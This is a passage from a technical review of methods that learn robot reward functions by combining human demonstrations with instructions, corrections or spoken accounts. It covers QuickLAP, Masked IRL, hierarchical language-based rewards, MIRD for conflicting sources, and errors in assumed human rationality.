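| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Instructions helped most at the start, and by the end the moves alone were nearly sufficient. The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions and at 0.87 when only the people did.

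However, the researchers wrote each instruction to suit the moves that followed, so the experiment shows how people combine two consistent signals, but not what they would do if the human asked for the blue door and the robot opened the red one. The model also assumes that speakers mention only steps from the best plan, though Ying and colleagues acknowledge that real speakers may forget a step or describe a worse plan. They also noticed that a few extra turns of standing idle could disturb the model's inferences.

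### Words that explain a correction

People also often explain physical corrections as they make them. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also leave her lane, so the movement doesn't show which change she wanted. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the likelihood of such a correction by the likelihood of the words that accompany it.

Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the cone. For each feature, a language model converts the remark into a suggested change in the weight, $\mu$, and a confidence rating, which determines the variance $\sigma^2$ of that suggestion. If the correction changed the feature by $\Delta\Phi$, the weight changes by

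$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1},$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the prior resists a change. The method lowers $\Lambda$ for features that the remark seems to be about.

For example, suppose $\Lambda$ is 1, the correction alone would raise the weight by 1, and the words alone would raise it by 3. With a clear remark ($\sigma^2 = 0.1$), the weight rises by 2.8. With a vague one ($\sigma^2 = 9$), it rises by 1.2. The method can therefore vary how much it relies on each signal, but it depends on the language model giving sensible confidence ratings.

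In simulations with a robot arm, the error in the recovered weights was 0.102 for physical corrections alone and 0.044 for the full method. A version that left the correction out of the formula did just as well, at 0.043. This "language only" version still gave the language model a description of the correction, so it used more information than the words alone.

The physical term was more useful with real people. Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car, and the full method had significantly lower error than either reduced version. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any of the features. Their steering could make up for these indirect remarks, although the remarks were hard to interpret rather than false.

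### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses whole demonstrations in which a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to any one preference. With few demonstrations, ordinary IRL can easily mistake a coincidence for a preference, for instance if the demonstrator kept away from the laptop and happened to pass close to the table.

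The method uses each signal to interpret the other:

1. If an instruction is vague, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. "Stay away" might become "stay away from the table".
2. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number in the state as relevant or irrelevant. This list of marks is the mask.
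3. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model whenever its output changes.

The researchers scored each reward model by how often it picked the better of two trajectories. An earlier language-conditioned method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar score. Knowing which features matter can evidently replace many demonstrations, at least when the preferences concern a few features that can be named.

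To test the first step, the researchers removed part of each instruction, leaving only the relation ("stay close") or only the object ("table"). GPT-5 recovered the full instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. There were three objects and two relations, so guessing would succeed about 42 per cent of the time if both kinds of omission were equally common. The rewritten instructions also raised the masks' F1 score from 0.670 to 0.783. Precision rose from 0.531 to 0.705, while recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882.

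This is fairly direct evidence that a demonstration can repair an incomplete account. The later results on reward learning are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

They did not test false instructions. If someone says "stay away from the table" after steering around the laptop, the instruction is clear enough to produce a mask, and the mask would treat the laptop as irrelevant. Rational subgoals includes wrong descriptions in its training, but they are labeled as wrong. A harder test would swap, add or remove steps in some descriptions without labeling the changes, then measure how many descriptions the learner restored.

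Masked IRL also infers one set of preferences for a whole demonstration, without dividing it into events. In the corridor, it could mark the key's position as relevant, but it couldn't determine whether the walker wanted the key before or after the door.

### Finding gaps before asking

Demonstrations can also show which questions to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that people who care about a feature tend to treat it consistently. If several people carry a mug at the same height but at very different distances from a laptop, their demonstrations specify the height well but not the distance. The robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered the reward better with these requests than with random requests or passively collected data.

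Wide variation could also mean that people don't care about the laptop, in which case the robot has only asked an unnecessary question. In the corridor, the equivalent request is for a walk starting from cell 5.

Neither demonstrations nor accounts can adjust the weight of a feature that the analyst has left out. *FLEX*, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, therefore uses people's remarks to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or hide an irrelevant one.

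### Rewards from language alone

A language model can write a reward function directly from a description, which raises the question of whether the demonstration is needed. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o do this in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* for agents that choose among options. It wrote one reward for the agent's choice of option and another for how the agent carries out each option. The first reward could also depend on the previous option.

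The two levels matter for instructions about order. In one task, an agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs. A flat reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what the agent delivered last. The researchers generated 24 candidate rewards for each method and task, then discarded those that contained coding errors or stopped the agent from completing the task. The table shows the percentage of the remaining candidates that led the agent to follow all the instructions perfectly.

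| Task | Flat rewards | Hierarchical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rescue supplies, one type at a time | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| Carrying apples and eggs alternately | 0 | 62.5 |
| Chopping vegetables in a preferred order | 10.0 | 92.9 |

Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and chopping tasks also preferred the hierarchical agents. For following the chopping order, they rated the hierarchical agents 4.47 out of 5 on average and the flat ones 1.70.

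These results show that language can specify order and manner in considerable detail without a demonstration. But the percentages also imply that only 13 of GPT-4o's 24 hierarchical candidates in the rescue task and 14 in the chopping task passed the earlier checks, so nearly half were unusable. Finding those failures required training agents in a simulator.

The researchers also supplied the options in advance, including "chop onion", so the method didn't have to discover any events. If a person wrote the wrong chopping order, the method would reward that order. A single demonstration could reveal the mistake because chopping visibly changes the ingredients. Qian and colleagues leave combining their rewards with demonstrations to future work.

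### When two sources conflict

Multiplying likelihoods works well if the analyst has roughly the right model of each source's errors. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers what to do when at least one model is wrong. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices could infer conflicting preferences, each with high confidence.

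Combining two conflicting sources can make the analyst more certain about a value that neither source supports. Suppose Alice's words suggest that the weight on cake is 0 and her choices suggest that it is 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both estimates are normal distributions, multiplying them gives a weight of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The paper's alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviour instead of reward weights. It simulates an agent that follows one source's reward in some demonstrations and the other's in the rest, then uses IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixture. Varying the proportions produces a range of rewards. The paper proves that following any of them earns, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

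That guarantee limits the damage from combining sources, but it doesn't protect against a bad source. The method also assumes the sources are right wherever they agree. A more cautious version lets the weight on each feature come from either source, which allows for errors in both.

The two versions act differently in a toy kitchen where one reward is high for cake, the other is high for toast, and both are modest for pasta. Making dough for cake or toast uses up the flour needed for pasta. The first version makes the dough because neither source ranks pasta first. The cautious version keeps the flour in case each source is wrong about its top-ranked dish.

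A compromise between possible goals makes sense when a robot has to decide what to do next, but it is less helpful for reconstructing what someone did. Dough may be a good compromise between cake and toast, but the corridor walker didn't go halfway between the shelf and the window. For past events, it is better to keep both explanations and give each a probability.

### Misjudging the noise

The relative weight of a demonstration and an account depends on how reliable the analyst assumes each one to be. In the window example, the walker moved towards her goal with probability 0.9, and the report favoured the window by 60 to one. The conclusion changes if the analyst assumes a different probability for her steps:

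| Assumed probability of a step towards the goal | Odds from the walk alone | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 to 1 for the shelf | 12 to 1 for the window |
| 0.9 | 6,561 to 1 for the shelf | 109 to 1 for the shelf |
| 0.99 | 96 million to 1 for the shelf | 1.6 million to 1 for the shelf |

An analyst who underestimates the walker's competence will therefore believe the false report. Overestimating it can lead the analyst to reject an accurate account. Suppose the walker stepped back from cell 3 to cell 2 on her way out, and the account includes no detour to the shelf. If speakers leave out a real detour one time in five, the account favours a stumble by five to one. The prior also favours a stumble, by four to one, because a detour requires two extra segments. With the correct competence value of 0.9, the combined odds favour a stumble by about two to one. With 0.99, they favour a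 detour by about five to one.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot. When they inferred rewards from one kind of feedback at a time, overestimating people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it. They advise choosing a low rationality value when a good estimate isn't available.

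That advice doesn't carry over directly to two signals, because lowering the assumed reliability of the demonstration gives the account more influence. Estimating both values would be safer. Ghosal and colleagues did this for their feedback types by giving people known goals and measuring how closely their responses fitted those goals. In a study with seven people, the fitted values improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. An analyst could do the same for accounts by assigning people tasks, then asking them to describe what they did.

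A better noise level can't correct every kind of error. In simulations, it helped when the demonstrator was short-sighted but not when she was too optimistic about the results of her actions. Similarly, a speaker who always rearranges a story into the usual order makes a systematic error that a single reliability figure won't describe well.

### Errors in both signals

Combining two reliable sources helps little if both leave the same questions open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward when each resolves some ambiguity that the other can't. It also notes that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity when they come from the same environment. An account of the corridor is useful because the speaker may know about the key. A speaker who saw only the walker's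 position would have no more evidence about the key than the analyst does.

If such a speaker guesses that she went for the key, the joint model could count the guess as independent evidence. The same problem can arise when annotators or vision-language models label a recording, since their labels are interpretations of the demonstration. Masked IRL has a similar problem. If GPT-5 misreads a demonstration while clarifying an instruction, the new instruction will agree with the misreading, and the method will then train on the demonstration and the new instruction together.

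A demonstrator who narrates her own actions has better access to her goals, but a mistaken belief can affect both her words and her movements. Suppose the walker wants the fire exit and believes that the door at cell 6 leads to it, when it actually leads to a storeroom. She walks straight there and says "I went to the door." Because her words match her path, an analyst would infer that she wanted that door. A robot that learned this goal might take her to the storeroom instead of the exit during a fire.

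The joint model makes this agreement look more convincing than it is. If each signal misleads the analyst 10 per cent of the time, both will do so at once only 1 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if one false belief causes both. To allow for this, the model needs to include what the demonstrator believed as well as what she wanted. A longer recording could also help, because it might show her opening the storeroom door, seeing the boxes inside and going to look for the real exit.
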